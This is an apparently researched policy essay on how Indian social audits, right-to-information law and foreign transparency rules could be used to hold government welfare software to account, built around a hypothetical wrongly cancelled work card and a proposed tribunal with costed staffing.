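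Auditors can also ask residents to put their own questions to the assistant through the ordinary website or phone line, and record the answers. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues rank this kind of experiment as the method that most directly involves a community. The questions would be in the local dialect, and the assistant would be less likely to treat them as a test.

### Who would see what

It would be safest to give each group only the access it needs for its part of the audit. A village meeting, for example, does not need the software's code and should not hear everyone's fraud scores.

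| Who | What they would see | Main risk | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person affected | Her own decision log, at home | It may contain someone else's details | Hide the other person's name and show only which details matched |
| The public hearing | A plain account of what the software does, totals for the village, and the cases of people who agree | Shame for honest people under suspicion | Read out no scores or fraud flags by name |
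| Anyone online | General rules, error rates by district and group, and the auditors' methods | Small totals may identify someone | Combine villages until each total is at least ten |
| A sworn technical team | All the logs, exact cut-offs, group labels, query access and code | Leaks of personal data or software | Replace names with codes, ban copying and record everything the team opens |

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by the access they typically have. Residents, civil society groups and outside researchers can usually only query the system, while regulators may see documents, logs and sometimes the system's inner workings. An Indian social audit unit is a state body that works through residents, so it could reasonably have a technical team with the same access as a regulator.

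Removing names is not enough to protect people in a small community. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues recommend replacing birth dates with ages, exact figures with ranges and addresses with the name of the local authority. But everyone in a village of 500 households may know the only 71-year-old widow whose pension stopped in March. Records of individual cases should therefore stay with the technical team, even without names.

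The security risk also depends on the material. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) compare what an auditor gains from each kind of access with the harm a leak could do. They conclude that policies and organisation charts carry so little risk that auditors should always see them. Weights and logs carry the most risk, but an auditor who can't see them can offer no assurance about the model itself. For sensitive material, Casper and colleagues suggest secure research rooms, legal duties of confidentiality, and systems that let auditors run any test on a model but not copy it.

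Departments often argue that openness would help cheats, but this is a better reason to hide the exact cut-off of a fraud score than to hide the rules of record matching. A man who collects his dead mother's pension might avoid a match by changing the spelling of her name, but the office that keeps the pension list would have to accept the change. Knowing that her card had matched on name alone would not help Kamla cheat.

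A department can also discourage cheating by checking more claims, but checks sometimes wrongly flag honest people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) simulates this tradeoff for a firm that checks applicants who may have faked part of their application. On a scale from 0 to 1, the firm does best with a checking level of about 0.80, but society does best at 0.75, because the firm doesn't bear the harm of false accusations. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions. A welfare department might have the same incentive to check too much, which is another reason for auditors to count wrongful flags.

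The village would have to trust the technical team on much of this, and a team that spends months with a vendor may grow too friendly with it. Villagers could test the team with cases whose facts they already know. Before the hearing, they might choose ten households, including Kamla's if she agrees, and ask the team to explain what the software did with each one. If the explanation for Kamla's card mentioned a husband, villagers would know that something was wrong, because she has never had one.

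## Which records can the public already obtain by law?

Without waiting for a social audit, Kamla can ask why software cancelled her work card. India's Right to Information (RTI) Act of 2005 lets any citizen request records from a public office for a small fee, and the office normally has thirty days to answer. But the Act doesn't require anyone to tell her that software was involved. Elsewhere she might get a warning without any records, or find a public list of systems but have no way to complain.

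*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty that binds an agency from a right that the affected person can invoke. If an official ignored the rule, Kamla could enforce a right herself, but she could only hope that somebody inside government would enforce a duty. The last column of the table applies this distinction to six laws and policies.

| Law or policy | List of systems in use | Notice to the person | Access to records | What people outside government can enforce |
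|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: RTI Act | None required | None, though officials owe people reasons for decisions | On request, with exemptions | Any citizen can appeal to an information commission |
| European Union: AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Public database of high-risk systems | Yes | An explanation, but not the records | The affected person can demand the explanation and complain to a regulator |
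| United Kingdom: algorithm register | Public register | No | Only under the separate freedom of information law | Nothing under the register itself |
| Canada: federal directive and AI register | Public register | Yes | Published impact assessments | No new right, and the government can rewrite the directive |
| United States: federal memorandum of April 2025 | Public inventories | No longer | Only under the separate freedom of information law | The affected person can use the agency's own appeal process |
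| North Carolina: rules on the state's own AI | Inventories, with high-risk uses open to public review | Yes, as an agency duty | The case file, when appealing a benefits decision | Only the ordinary benefits appeal |

### What an Indian citizen can ask for

The RTI Act covers contracts, logbooks and electronic data, so it would cover a decision log if the department has one. It also requires public authorities to give affected people the reasons for administrative decisions. An official who delays without good cause must personally pay a fine for each day of delay. Nikhil Dey described this penalty to the AI Now Institute as unique among the world's information laws.

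However, the Act gives access only to existing records, and Kamla has to know what to ask for. If the office replies that it cancelled her card "as a duplicate", she will not know to ask for the matching score unless she suspects that software was involved.

Published statistics help even less with individual cases. LibTech India (2026) compared the numbers of workers in the employment programme's public database on 29 June and 14 July, just before and after the new Act took effect. The numbers fell sharply, and Bihar, Uttar Pradesh and Telangana accounted for about three quarters of the net fall in registered workers. Similar falls had coincided with earlier digital requirements, including a facial recognition check added in 2026. But LibTech India had only the totals for the two dates, with no log of deletions or reasons for them. If a district removes 900 workers and registers 500 new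 ones, the totals show a fall of 400, but not that 900 people were removed or whether they had died, moved away or failed a face scan.

### The change to the privacy exemption

Researchers who want the reasons have to ask for records about named people, and a 2025 change in the law made these requests easier to refuse. Section 8(1)(j) of the RTI Act previously let officials withhold personal information only if it had no connection with public activity or interest, or if releasing it would be an unwarranted invasion of privacy. Even then, they had to release it if they were satisfied that the larger public interest justified doing so. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 replaced the whole clause with "information which relates to personal information". The new wording took effect on 13 November 2025, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Synopsis and List of Dates and Events*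 (2026), a petition against the change that sets out both versions.

The Ministry of Electronics & IT denies that this reduces access to records, citing section 8(2) of the RTI Act, which still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. But under that section an authority "may" release the information. The old clause withdrew the exemption once the public interest test was met, so officials now have more room to refuse requests.

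An early ruling suggests that the difference matters. In the Central Information Commission's *Jawaharlal Sethia vs Khadi & Village Industries Commission* (2026), a man asked a public body for a committee report and internal notes about a loan waiver scheme. More than fifteen months after his request, the commissioner upheld the body's refusal. She added that because of the 2023 Act, public authorities no longer had to justify withholding personal data "by weighing Public interest against privacy". Her order did not discuss section 8(2).

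This was a weak test of the law because the applicant missed the hearing, the official had originally refused under the old wording, and the commissioner also relied on a 2012 Supreme Court judgment. She could have reached the same result without her remark about the new Act. But the Central Information Commission also cited the amendment when it refused access to an official's service records, so commissions may be starting to cite it routinely.

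The Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the challenge to the amendment. In February 2026 it refused to suspend the amendment and sent the case to a larger bench, as ThePrint's *Larger SC bench to hear challenge to DPDP amendment* (2026) reported. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to DPDP Act* describes a hearing that August, at which a lawyer for the petitioners argued that officials could now withhold details of welfare schemes and ration cards. One judge said the court would have to consider whether Parliament could impose a "blanket prohibition" on disclosing digital personal information, or whether the constitution required something more proportionate.

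On 27 October, the court asked the government to respond to another petition, from digital news publishers. Business Standard's *RTI vs privacy* (2026) gave the next hearing date as 17 November. The publishers had also asked the court to suspend the disputed provisions in the meantime, according to Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026).

### Can auditors still read out the names?

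A social audit needs lists of names, not just totals. In The Wire's *Data Protection for Whom?*, development economist Dipa Sinha argues that the new data protection regime prohibits sharing such lists unless each person consents, which is nearly impossible in an audit of thousands of people.

The village's right to the employment programme's wage rolls comes from the employment law, not the RTI Act. The amended clause removes an obligation to release personal information under the RTI Act, but it does not forbid anyone to release it. The data protection Act also exempts personal data that another law requires someone to publish. The Indian Express (2025) reported that the information technology minister relied on this exemption in April 2025, when he said that records of welfare programmes such as the rural employment scheme would stay open.

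But the exemption does not fully resolve the critics' concerns. The Wire objects that it cannot justify the amendment, and the structure of the two laws supports this, because the exemption limits what the data protection Act covers, while the new ground for refusal is in the RTI Act. The minister was also speaking about the old employment programme. LibTech India warned, in Down To Earth's *VB-GRAMG Act will impact transparency and public scrutiny*, that it was unclear how much detail about individual workers the new programme would have to publish. If the ministry adopts the draft audit rules, they would largely settle this for the papers they list.

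Public access to named lists is therefore fairly secure where a law requires a social audit or publication, and much less secure elsewhere. Villagers checking a state pension scheme with no such law would have to rely on the RTI Act, and an official could refuse them the list. Volunteers who compile their own digital lists may also have to meet the data protection Act's consent rules, which start in May 2027.

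Publishing names can harm the people named. Sinha accepts that leaked bank details and identity numbers expose poor people to fraud, and even a bare list of widows with pensions could help a swindler find victims. In 2018, an expert committee proposed a narrower exemption that would have let officials withhold personal data only where disclosure risked grave harm, such as identity theft, discrimination or blackmail. Under that rule, an auditor could still read out a pensioner's name and payment but not her account number.

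The data protection Act may not help Kamla see her own file. Its right of access applies only to organisations that process data with a person's consent, and the state can often process welfare data without consent. Her file may also contain the other woman's details, and under the new clause an official might withhold the whole comparison instead of blacking out those details.

### Data for gig workers

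Some Indian states have given workers access to data that private companies hold about them. Rajasthan's 2023 law on gig workers, who find jobs through apps, provides for a state-run system that records payments on those apps. Karnataka's 2025 law requires companies to explain to workers, in a language they know, how to ask about automated systems that affect things such as fares and earnings.

Dey told the AI Now Institute that companies resisted these demands by saying the data was personal. A union leader who drove for Uber replied that he supplied the car, the fuel and the insurance, "and yet my data is kept secret from me for my privacy". His reply shows a weakness in many privacy refusals, because privacy is a reason to withhold a record from strangers but seldom from the person it describes.

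The same argument would work for Kamla's decision log, but it would not open other households' records. Dey also refers to workers' "potential use" of the data, and the laws are too new to judge how much the platforms will hand over in practice.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering all four questions. Public authorities that use a high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, must register that use in a public database. They must also tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main reasons for the outcome, and can complain to the regulator.

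Before first using the system, the authority must assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how staff will supervise the system and how people can complain. The regulator receives the results, but the public database contains only a summary. Police, migration and border systems go into a section of the database that the public can't see.

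Most of this is not yet in force. Gaikwad and colleagues note that an amendment postponed these obligations, like the Act's logging rules, until December 2027. The right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act, but it also applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice it will probably be delayed too.

There is a possible gap in Kamla's case. A system on the high-risk list doesn't count as high-risk if it performs only a "narrow procedural task", and one example in the Act's preamble is software that detects duplicates among many applications. A department could argue that its card-matching software does this. Her lawyer would reply that the task stops being procedural once officials cancel cards because of it, and that software which profiles people always counts as high-risk. A provider that claims the exception must still register the system, so someone could at least find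 it and dispute the claim.

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given Europeans the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. This right doesn't cover many welfare cases, because an official usually signs the decision. However, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

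### Registers in Britain and Canada

Britain was early to adopt a national standard for publishing information about government algorithms. *Toward Meaningful Transparency and Accountability of AI Algorithms in Public Service Delivery* (Stankovich, Behrens and Burchell, 2023) reports that the standard began in late 2021 as a template that public bodies were encouraged to complete. The standard covers tools that deal directly with the public, such as chatbots, and others that meet certain risk criteria. In 2024 the government made the register compulsory for its departments, but through policy, not statute.

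Departments were slow to publish records at first. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that they had published only 33 by that January. Yet more than a third of the 87 public bodies that answered a National Audit Office survey in 2023 were already using AI. These figures don't show exactly how complete the register was, because nobody had a full list of the systems that belonged in it, so auditors can't treat a missing entry as evidence that a department uses no AI.

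Freedom of information requests have sometimes revealed more. In 2024 the Public Law Project, a British legal charity, used one to get the welfare department's internal assessment of software that looked for fraud in claims for advance benefit payments. The department had found that the software wrongly picked out people from some groups more often than others. It blacked out which age groups were affected, arguing that this information would help people cheat, so the people affected could not tell whether the disparity concerned them.

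Canada's federal register listed more than 400 systems when it appeared in November 2025, far more than Britain's had at the start of that year. No one seems to have measured how many systems are missing from it. According to a study that Gaikwad and colleagues cite, the register makes systems visible but not contestable. A separate directive requires departments to warn people about automated decisions and explain them, but the government can amend it without going to parliament. A broader AI bill lapsed in January 2025.

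### The United States

American federal policy shows how easily a government can withdraw protections that are not in a statute. Agencies have had to keep inventories of their AI since December 2020. A 2024 memorandum added notice to affected people, a chance to opt out, human review and appeals. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the inventories, human oversight and appeals, but dropped notice and opt-out. A benefits claimant can still appeal, but she may not know that AI was involved and so has little reason to question it.

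Even binding federal rules don't guarantee complete records. Gaikwad and colleagues mention a review of public records that could confirm compliance with fewer than 40 per cent of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have carried out some of the others without leaving a public record.

Gaikwad and colleagues studied North Carolina as its rules were taking shape. They read 49 documents, 31 about North Carolina and one from each of 18 other states. They used language models to help classify the text and checked the results themselves. They also interviewed nine members of the state's AI council, five before and four after it released a plan called the Roadmap in July 2026.

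Gaikwad and colleagues found that agencies had to make their AI use visible to the state before residents gained any rights they could use. Agencies must keep inventories and set up oversight teams. One policy states that an agency "shall provide notice" to people its AI may affect, but includes a disclaimer that it creates no right enforceable against the state. The researchers found no rule in force that gives residents a right, specific to AI, to challenge or correct a decision. The Roadmap recommends disclosing the use of AI in benefits decisions by March 2027, but it is advisory.

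Benefits claimants in North Carolina can appeal to a county hearing, then a state hearing and then a court, and can read their case file during the appeal. A successful appeal could correct one claimant's record without exposing the software's other mistakes.

Gaikwad and colleagues explain the order of events partly by who had the power to act. The governor could order inventories without the legislature, but enforceable rights required legislation, and two relevant bills had stalled in committee. Inventories also fit existing office routines, whereas a complaints process needs staff and legal authority. One council member said, "The strategic roadmap has recommendations, the budget has mandates". Another heard more from vendors than from constituents.

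Gaikwad and colleagues suggest that inventories and public plans may build trust before people have any protection, leading legislators to treat the problem as solved. They call this "legitimacy before protection" and admit that they have not shown it happening. The test will be whether the Roadmap's promised disclosures reach claimants and tell them how to appeal, and whether matching bills follow in 2027. The researchers did not interview any residents, and a single report from each of the other states is not enough to show whether those states followed the same path.

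Indian citizens gained an enforceable right to government records two decades ago, but no general law requires officials to list the AI systems that citizens might ask about.

In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act with a law on automated technology in "consequential decisions". The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and provides for notice, correction and human review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, so even someone with a strong case would depend on the attorney general choosing to take it.

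### When officials refuse

Refusals based on trade secrets are probably the hardest for an outsider to assess. A vendor that spent years improving its matching software has a fair reason not to give it to competitors, and some good vendors might not bid if every contract required them to publish their code. But agencies can also cite trade secrets to withhold much more than code. In October 2026, a Business Standard headline reported that India's Election Commission had cited "trade secrets" to withhold details of its revision of the voter rolls while saying that no new software had been developed.

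Indian law protects trade secrets less strongly than personal information. Section 8(1)(d) of the RTI Act exempts trade secrets only if disclosure would harm a company's competitive position, and even then they can be released if the larger public interest warrants it. Since the 2025 amendment, the personal information clause has had no public interest test of its own. Kamla's village might therefore have a stronger argument for seeing the software's matching rules than for seeing the list of people whose cards it matched. No Indian ruling appears to have decided either question for welfare software.

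In Spain, the Civio Foundation asked for the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, after finding that it rejected some eligible people. Lower courts accepted the government's objections about intellectual property and security, but the Supreme Court reversed their decisions in September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio access. BOSCO applied fixed rules and belonged to the state, so the ruling may help less when a private vendor owns the program.

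In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice chose a more limited remedy for an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand, not just a mathematical formula. A company could instead tell her how the result would have changed if her details had been different. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to the regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

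In 2017, a federal judge in Houston, Texas, considered a third possibility, which was to let a company keep its software secret but stop a public agency from using the results for serious decisions. The Houston school district judged teachers partly by scores that a private company calculated with secret software, and teachers had no way to check their own scores. The judge let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial and suggested that this would be the remedy if they won, but the parties settled first. This approach may be the most persuasive to an agency, because it makes secrecy a drawback of the product the agency chose.

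Refusals on security grounds need more care, because details of how a system is protected could help an attacker. The Dutch government argued that openness would help cheats when it withheld the risk model behind SyRI, software that combined data from different agencies to look for welfare fraud. In 2020, a court found that the law behind SyRI did too little to protect private life, partly because nobody outside could check how the system worked. The government had a legitimate reason for some secrecy, but it showed the court too little to prove that the system was fair.

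### Contract terms that avoid the dispute

Many of these arguments start too late, after a vendor has signed a contract that never mentioned auditors. India's RTI Act reaches only information that a public authority holds or controls. If the logs are on a contractor's server and the department has no right to copy them, Kamla's request may produce an honest reply that the department has no such record. A department could prevent this by putting a few terms in the contract:

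- The department owns the decision logs and regularly receives a copy that it can read without the vendor's software.
- Before signing, the vendor marks the specific passages it considers trade secrets and explains why. The department may release everything else.
- Official auditors may inspect the secret passages under a duty of confidentiality.
- The vendor keeps each version of the software for as long as an audit or appeal might need it.
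- The vendor supplies a plain explanation of any decision that someone disputes.
- If the vendor withholds these records, the department may stop payment and stop using the software against claimants.

Amsterdam's standard clauses for buying algorithms similarly separate the information the city needs to explain a decision to residents from technical details such as source code, which auditors may see in confidence.

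Such terms cost money, and a small department has little power to impose them on a large AI company. For example, a contractor that sells an assistant built on a commercial language model may not have access to the model's weights either. But the contractor controls its instructions to the model, the documents it connects and the record of conversations, so the department can insist on those without asking the AI company for anything.

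In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so if the department never asks for the logs, a villager can't demand them under the contract. Gaikwad and colleagues found the same weakness in North Carolina's notice policy. The state could reduce this problem by making the social audit unit a party to the contract, with its own right to the records.

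## How could a social audit be adapted to an AI system?

A village audit works best when the person who caused a problem can also fix it, as the secretary at Jawaja did when he returned the families' money. At Kamla's village meeting, the block official can restore her work card, but he can't change the matching rule that led his office to cancel it. Somebody in the state capital chose that rule, and a company in another city may have written the software. If the software runs next month with the same rule, it will probably mark her card as a duplicate again.

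Correcting errors one village at a time would also be slow. Suppose a bad setting wrongly cancels three cards in each of 5,000 villages. The villages would have to find and correct 15,000 cases one by one, and a village that missed its audit that year would correct none. An engineer could change the setting in an afternoon but may never hear what people said at the meetings. In his interview with the AI Now Institute, Nikhil Dey paraphrased the official attitude as "It's done by our machines, we will sort it out somewhere."

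Leaving the final decision to a person does not solve this problem. Hindustan Times' *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G* (2026) describes AI in the new employment programme as flagging possible irregularities but not approving or rejecting projects by itself. That is a sensible safeguard, but the block official can still say he followed the computer, and the people who set it up can say the decision was his. A hearing needs both present to find out who was responsible.

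### A second hearing in the state capital

A workable design would keep the village audit and add a second level above it. Some parts already exist in Indian law or practice. The rest are proposals, and no state appears to have tried them together.

| Stage | What exists or is in the 2026 draft rules | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Residents check individual cases | Home visits and a village meeting | Visits to households whose cards officials cancelled |
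| The state audit unit pools the cases | Online findings and a yearly summary for the national audit office | A common form for software errors, and a duty to look for patterns |
| A technical team tests the system | The national audit office may audit information technology | A standing team that must investigate when the unit asks |
| A state hearing questions those responsible | Block hearings, and district hearings in some states | A hearing that the department and the vendor must attend |
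| An independent body gives orders | Ombudspersons and courts | A tribunal that can order correction, repayment or suspension across the state |

In Kamla's case, the first change would be to get a list of the cards cancelled since the last audit. The audit team would visit those households before the village meeting, even if they were not on any wage roll. The auditor would record a few facts in the same format everywhere, such as the reason for the cancellation shown on the official's screen, what the household said about it, and what neighbours or documents confirmed.

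Once the village meeting had established that Kamla and the other woman were two different people, the block office would have to restore Kamla's card provisionally within days, without waiting for anyone to explain the software. If officials later proved that the card was a duplicate, they could cancel it again.

Meanwhile, the state unit would look for the cause. If clerks' mistakes normally produce a disputed duplicate in about one village in fifty, a unit that has audited 200 villages would expect to find such cases in about four. If it finds them in thirty villages across six districts, clerks' mistakes are a very unlikely explanation. The law could require the unit to call in the technical team whenever the same fault appeared in, say, ten villages in at least two districts, so that a nervous director could not decline to do so because the matter seemed too delicate.

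Most states already have a body that could do this pooling. According to a ministry answer published by the Parliament of India, 27 states and one union territory have independent social audit units. If several states bought the same software, their units could also warn each other.

The technical team reruns Kamla's case and finds that an update in October 2026 lowered the match score needed to flag a duplicate from 90 to 80. Officials have since cancelled 18,000 cards across the state after the software flagged them. The team visits a random sample of 200 of the affected households and finds that 80 of the cancellations were wrong. It estimates that about 7,200 cards were wrongly cancelled statewide, give or take 1,200.

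The head of the department, the agency that runs the database, the vendor and some of the block officials who confirmed the flags would then answer questions at the state hearing. People would ask who requested the lower score, whether anyone tested it first, and why so few officials noticed the mistakes. The vendor could discuss its code privately with the technical team, but it would have to answer those questions in public. Kamla wouldn't need to travel to the capital, because ten of the affected villages, chosen by lot, could each send a delegate. The unit would pay the delegates' fares and lost wages.

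Fewer independent people may take part in hearings above village level. *Social Audit of Fourteenth Finance Commission (FFC) Grants* (Sinha and Sajja, 2020) studied audits of central grants to village councils in Jharkhand, where a jury sits at the hearings. Jury members took part more at village level than at block or district level. The audit took seven days in a village, but the block hearing took 15 days and the district hearing took two to three months. Cases about software should therefore skip the block and district hearings and go straight from the village to the state unit, because district officials cannot change the software's settings either.

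### Orders that a department must obey

A hearing can embarrass a department but can't force it to act. Dey, who has organised hearings for three decades, told the AI Now Institute that powerful people "learn how to become shameless very quickly". The design therefore needs a body with legal power, such as a small tribunal that includes a judge and somebody with technical training. The audit unit should not have this power, because it would then be judging its own accusations.

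The tribunal could give three kinds of order. One is a correction order, which in Kamla's case would restore every card cancelled since the update unless an official had visited the household and confirmed the duplicate. It would also return the match score to 90 until someone justified a lower one.

A repayment order would compensate households for lost work. If each of the 7,200 households had missed 20 days of work at 300 rupees a day, the total would be about 43 million rupees. The department should pay the households first, then recover the money from the vendor if the vendor changed the score without permission. Otherwise the households would have to wait while the department and the vendor argued.

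A suspension order would stop officials from acting on the software's flags until a new version passed the technical team's tests. The tribunal would have to decide what happens in the meantime. In the invented district, the software correctly marked 950 pensioners as dead and wrongly marked 990 living ones. At 1,000 rupees a month each, a two-month suspension would send 1.9 million rupees to the accounts of dead people. Leaving the software on for those two months would withhold 1.98 million rupees from living people. The sums are almost equal, but living pensioners may go hungry without the money, whereas the state can try to recover what it sent to the accounts of the dead.

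Suspending a face scanner is riskier, because switching it off could stop everyone's wages if a scan is the only way to record attendance. The order would have to require a return to a paper register on the same day. In urgent cases, the tribunal could suspend a system for thirty days without waiting for the state hearing. The order would lapse unless the tribunal renewed it after the hearing.

A case from Argentina suggests that inspection works best when somebody can act on the results. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes how two civil society groups challenged the constitutionality of a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires that was legally restricted to finding fugitives. Court-ordered technical examinations found that the system had been used to search for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. A court ruled the system unconstitutional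 in 2022.

A tribunal's order is useless if the department can't carry it out. Dey and colleagues describe how young Dalits in Rajasthan argued that the bodies responsible for acting on audit findings must be able to do so, a principle that India's national audit standards later adopted. For software, the department needs its own engineer or a contract that requires the vendor to make the changes the tribunal orders.

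The repair also has to hold in later versions of the system. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) points out that community findings often end up in written reports, which can't be rerun on a new version. It proposes turning them into repeatable tests, much as programmers keep tests for known bugs. Kamla's card and the other woman's could become one such test. The technical team would have to replace the women's names with two that are equally alike, so that the test still checks for the same fault. The team should also keep some tests secret so that the vendor can't fix only the cases it knows about.

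At the next village meeting, someone would read out the tribunal's order and the test results along with the usual action taken report.

### Pilots and proposals so far

The project closest to this design is still at an early stage. *Social Audits of AI* (Kumar and Khullar) sets out a plan by researchers at Georgia Tech, an American university, and Noora Health, a non-profit that teaches families to care for sick relatives. The plan follows the stages of an Indian social audit: gathering information, verifying records, helping people make claims, holding a public hearing and resolving the problems. The researchers would add interviews, tests of the algorithm and an analysis of its logs. The plan grew out of the same team's earlier work on how to evaluate AI's effects on care workers, *Nurturing Capabilities* (Khullar, Nalin and colleagues, 2025).

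The team planned to produce a framework in February 2026, run a pilot in July, share findings from September and present conference papers in 2027. It does not appear to have published any results by early December. Even a successful pilot could show only whether people can examine an AI system through a public hearing, not whether a reluctant department would obey one, because Noora Health is a willing partner.

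Other projects have tested parts of the idea. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports on three completed pilots, with the city of San José, a South African service for survivors of gender-based violence, and a wellness company in San Francisco. Participants predicted harms rather than checking records, so these were impact assessments, not social audits. Participants did not need expertise in AI to raise risks that technical audits alone would miss, such as the risk that a city tool might lead to the criminalisation of homeless people. The lab warns that such exercises risk becoming symbolic if nobody has committed to act on them.

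The British civic technology charity mySociety (2025) presented an EU-funded partnership with the auditing organisation Eticas. The partnership offers communities open data and tools for testing whether AI systems treat groups differently, but gives them no power over those systems.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 projects worldwide in which affected people or front-line staff could influence an AI system. These participants most often helped to define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee it, and less often to build it. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, so the catalogue may have missed similar work in India.

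Independent AI audits of any kind are rare in poorer countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work with Eticas, found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in ten years, although Latin American governments alone have at least 234 known algorithms. They attribute the shortage more to a lack of funded demand than to a lack of skill, and want funders to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Eticas would benefit from such a condition, but its experience supports the argument. Teams behind thirteen AI projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region opened their documents, code and data to Eticas in assessments arranged by the German development agency that supported the projects. India's rural development ministry pays for much of the employment programme and could set a similar condition.

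### Would another body do it better?

Existing institutions could do some of this work, and a few would do it better than a social audit. The table gives a rough judgment of each.

| Body | Errors it is best at finding | Independence | Speed | Cost | Power to compel a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level social audit | False records, and patterns across villages | Good only if the department can't control its money | Days for one card, months for the software | Low per village, but there are many villages | None without the new tribunal |
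| National audit office | Weak controls and wasted money | Strong | Often years | High per audit | Usually can only report |
| Specialist regulator | Breaches of technical rules | Doubtful when it inspects its own government | Months | High, because it needs scarce experts | Strong if the law covers public bodies |
| Ombudsman | Mistakes in one person's case | Depends on who appoints and pays | Weeks | Low per complaint | Usually limited to the case |
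| Courts | Unlawful systems that someone can afford to challenge | Strong | Often years | High for the person suing | Strongest |
| Citizens' panel | Bad purposes and foreseeable harms | Good unless the agency picks the members | Weeks or months | Moderate | Usually none |

Kamla's quickest route would probably be the ombudsperson. The New Indian Express' *Grievances under VB-G RAM G* (2026) reports that a new online platform will record complaints, awards and the action that follows. If the audit unit could search the platform, it might notice a pattern before the next round of village audits. But audit teams visit people at home, so they can hear from those who would never complain to an ombudsperson.

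A specialist regulator would understand the software better than either of them, but Hartmann and colleagues doubt that a state regulator is independent when it inspects automated systems that the state runs. Courts are more independent and can stop a system altogether, but somebody first has to discover the harm and pay a lawyer.

The national audit office may be the best home for the technical team. It is independent of the department and already audits government software. It also audits social audit units. For example, a report by the CAG of India on the employment programme in Karnataka covers the finances of that state's unit. The office's main weakness is that it is slow. The CAG's report on Assam's local bodies up to March 2024 came out in 2026, by which time a vendor could have replaced the software several times. The law should therefore give the team a deadline, perhaps ninety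 days from the social audit unit's request.

A citizens' panel can ask whether the state should use the software at all, which an audit of errors may never address. But a panel can't predict every error, as Amsterdam's experience showed. A state could use a panel before it buys a system and a social audit once the system is running.

### What it would cost

Telangana's social audit budget is a realistic starting point for estimating costs. *Evaluation of Society for Social Audit Accountability and Transparency (SSAAT), Telangana* (Sinha, Dheeraja and Sajja, 2024) reports that the state's audit unit spent 84 million rupees (about $1.1 million) on employment programme audits in 2020–21, or about 6,600 rupees for each of the state's 12,776 village councils. The unit was entitled to 0.5 per cent of the programme's spending and planned one round of audits a year. The law required two rounds, which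 would have needed at least 1 per cent.

Adding checks of AI systems to these audits would be cheaper than creating separate ones. The Jharkhand grant audits cost 12,997 rupees per village council in 2017–18 because the same teams were already auditing the employment programme. Sinha and Sajja estimate that separate audits would have cost 15,000 to 20,000 rupees.

If a state also hired ten technical staff at 100,000 rupees a month each, they would cost 12 million rupees a year, about a seventh of what Telangana's unit spent on employment audits. Finding the errors in the villages would cost more. Telangana had filled only 180 of its 442 posts for block auditors, who earned 16,810 rupees a month from September 2021. Filling the other 262 would cost about 53 million rupees a year, not counting travel. A state that hired the technical staff but left the auditor posts empty could test its software,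 but would have too few people to find out whom the software had harmed.

The unit helped to design this evaluation and wanted a larger budget, so it had some reason to stress its own difficulties. But the evaluation describes a financial rule that could seriously weaken an AI audit. The unit's director could not spend more than 200,000 rupees without approval from the rural development department's top civil servant. Ten technical staff would cost five times that amount every month, so the department could block an investigation of its own software by refusing approval. The unit had also borrowed from the department when central funds arrived late. Money for the technical team should come from another source, such as the national audit office's budget.

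### Objections to the design

At the village meeting, people would be asked whether Kamla and the other woman are the same person, which doesn't require them to judge complicated software. Zhao and colleagues also cite several studies in which ordinary users found problems that expert auditors had missed. A lack of technical knowledge would matter more at the state hearing, where the village delegates would depend on the technical team to explain its findings. The delegates should have their own adviser who can question the team.

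Some harms would never come up at a village meeting because no family could notice them from its own case. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of a system that scored 3.9 million children in an unnamed Latin American country for their risk of harm. Indigenous children got higher scores than others even though the developers had removed indigenous status from the data. The system also scored children aged 16 and 17, although the developers had left that age group out of its training. It failed to flag about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families.

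The technical team would therefore have to test every important system on a fixed schedule, even if nobody had complained. For harms like these, the evidence would come from the tests, and the hearing would be a place to report it and question officials about it. The law should also require publication. The commissioning institutions received the child-welfare audit in March 2020 and never released it, so the public can't check whether anyone fixed the faults.

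Fatigue is already a problem, even among paid auditors. Sinha and colleagues found that Telangana's auditors spent 12 to 15 days at a time away from home and that about 30 per cent left every year. Several went on strike in 2019 for better pay and more rest days. The unit said that too few staff and too much repetition had made the audits mechanical. A long questionnaire about AI would make this worse, so the extra questions should fit on one page and the state should fill the empty posts first. Residents may also tire if they report the same fault every six months and nothing changes. Restoring cards within days would give them some reason to keep coming.

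Pooling the cases would also create a list of every household that had disputed an official decision. An official could use it to take revenge, and a fraud department could use it to choose people to investigate. The unit should replace names with codes before pooling the cases, store the key to the codes separately, and delete the key once the cases are closed. The law should bar other departments from using the records. The technical team's visits could also give people away, since neighbours might guess that the software had flagged any house the team visited. A visit would reveal much less if the team also visited households that the software had not flagged, which it needs to do anyway to find missed cases.

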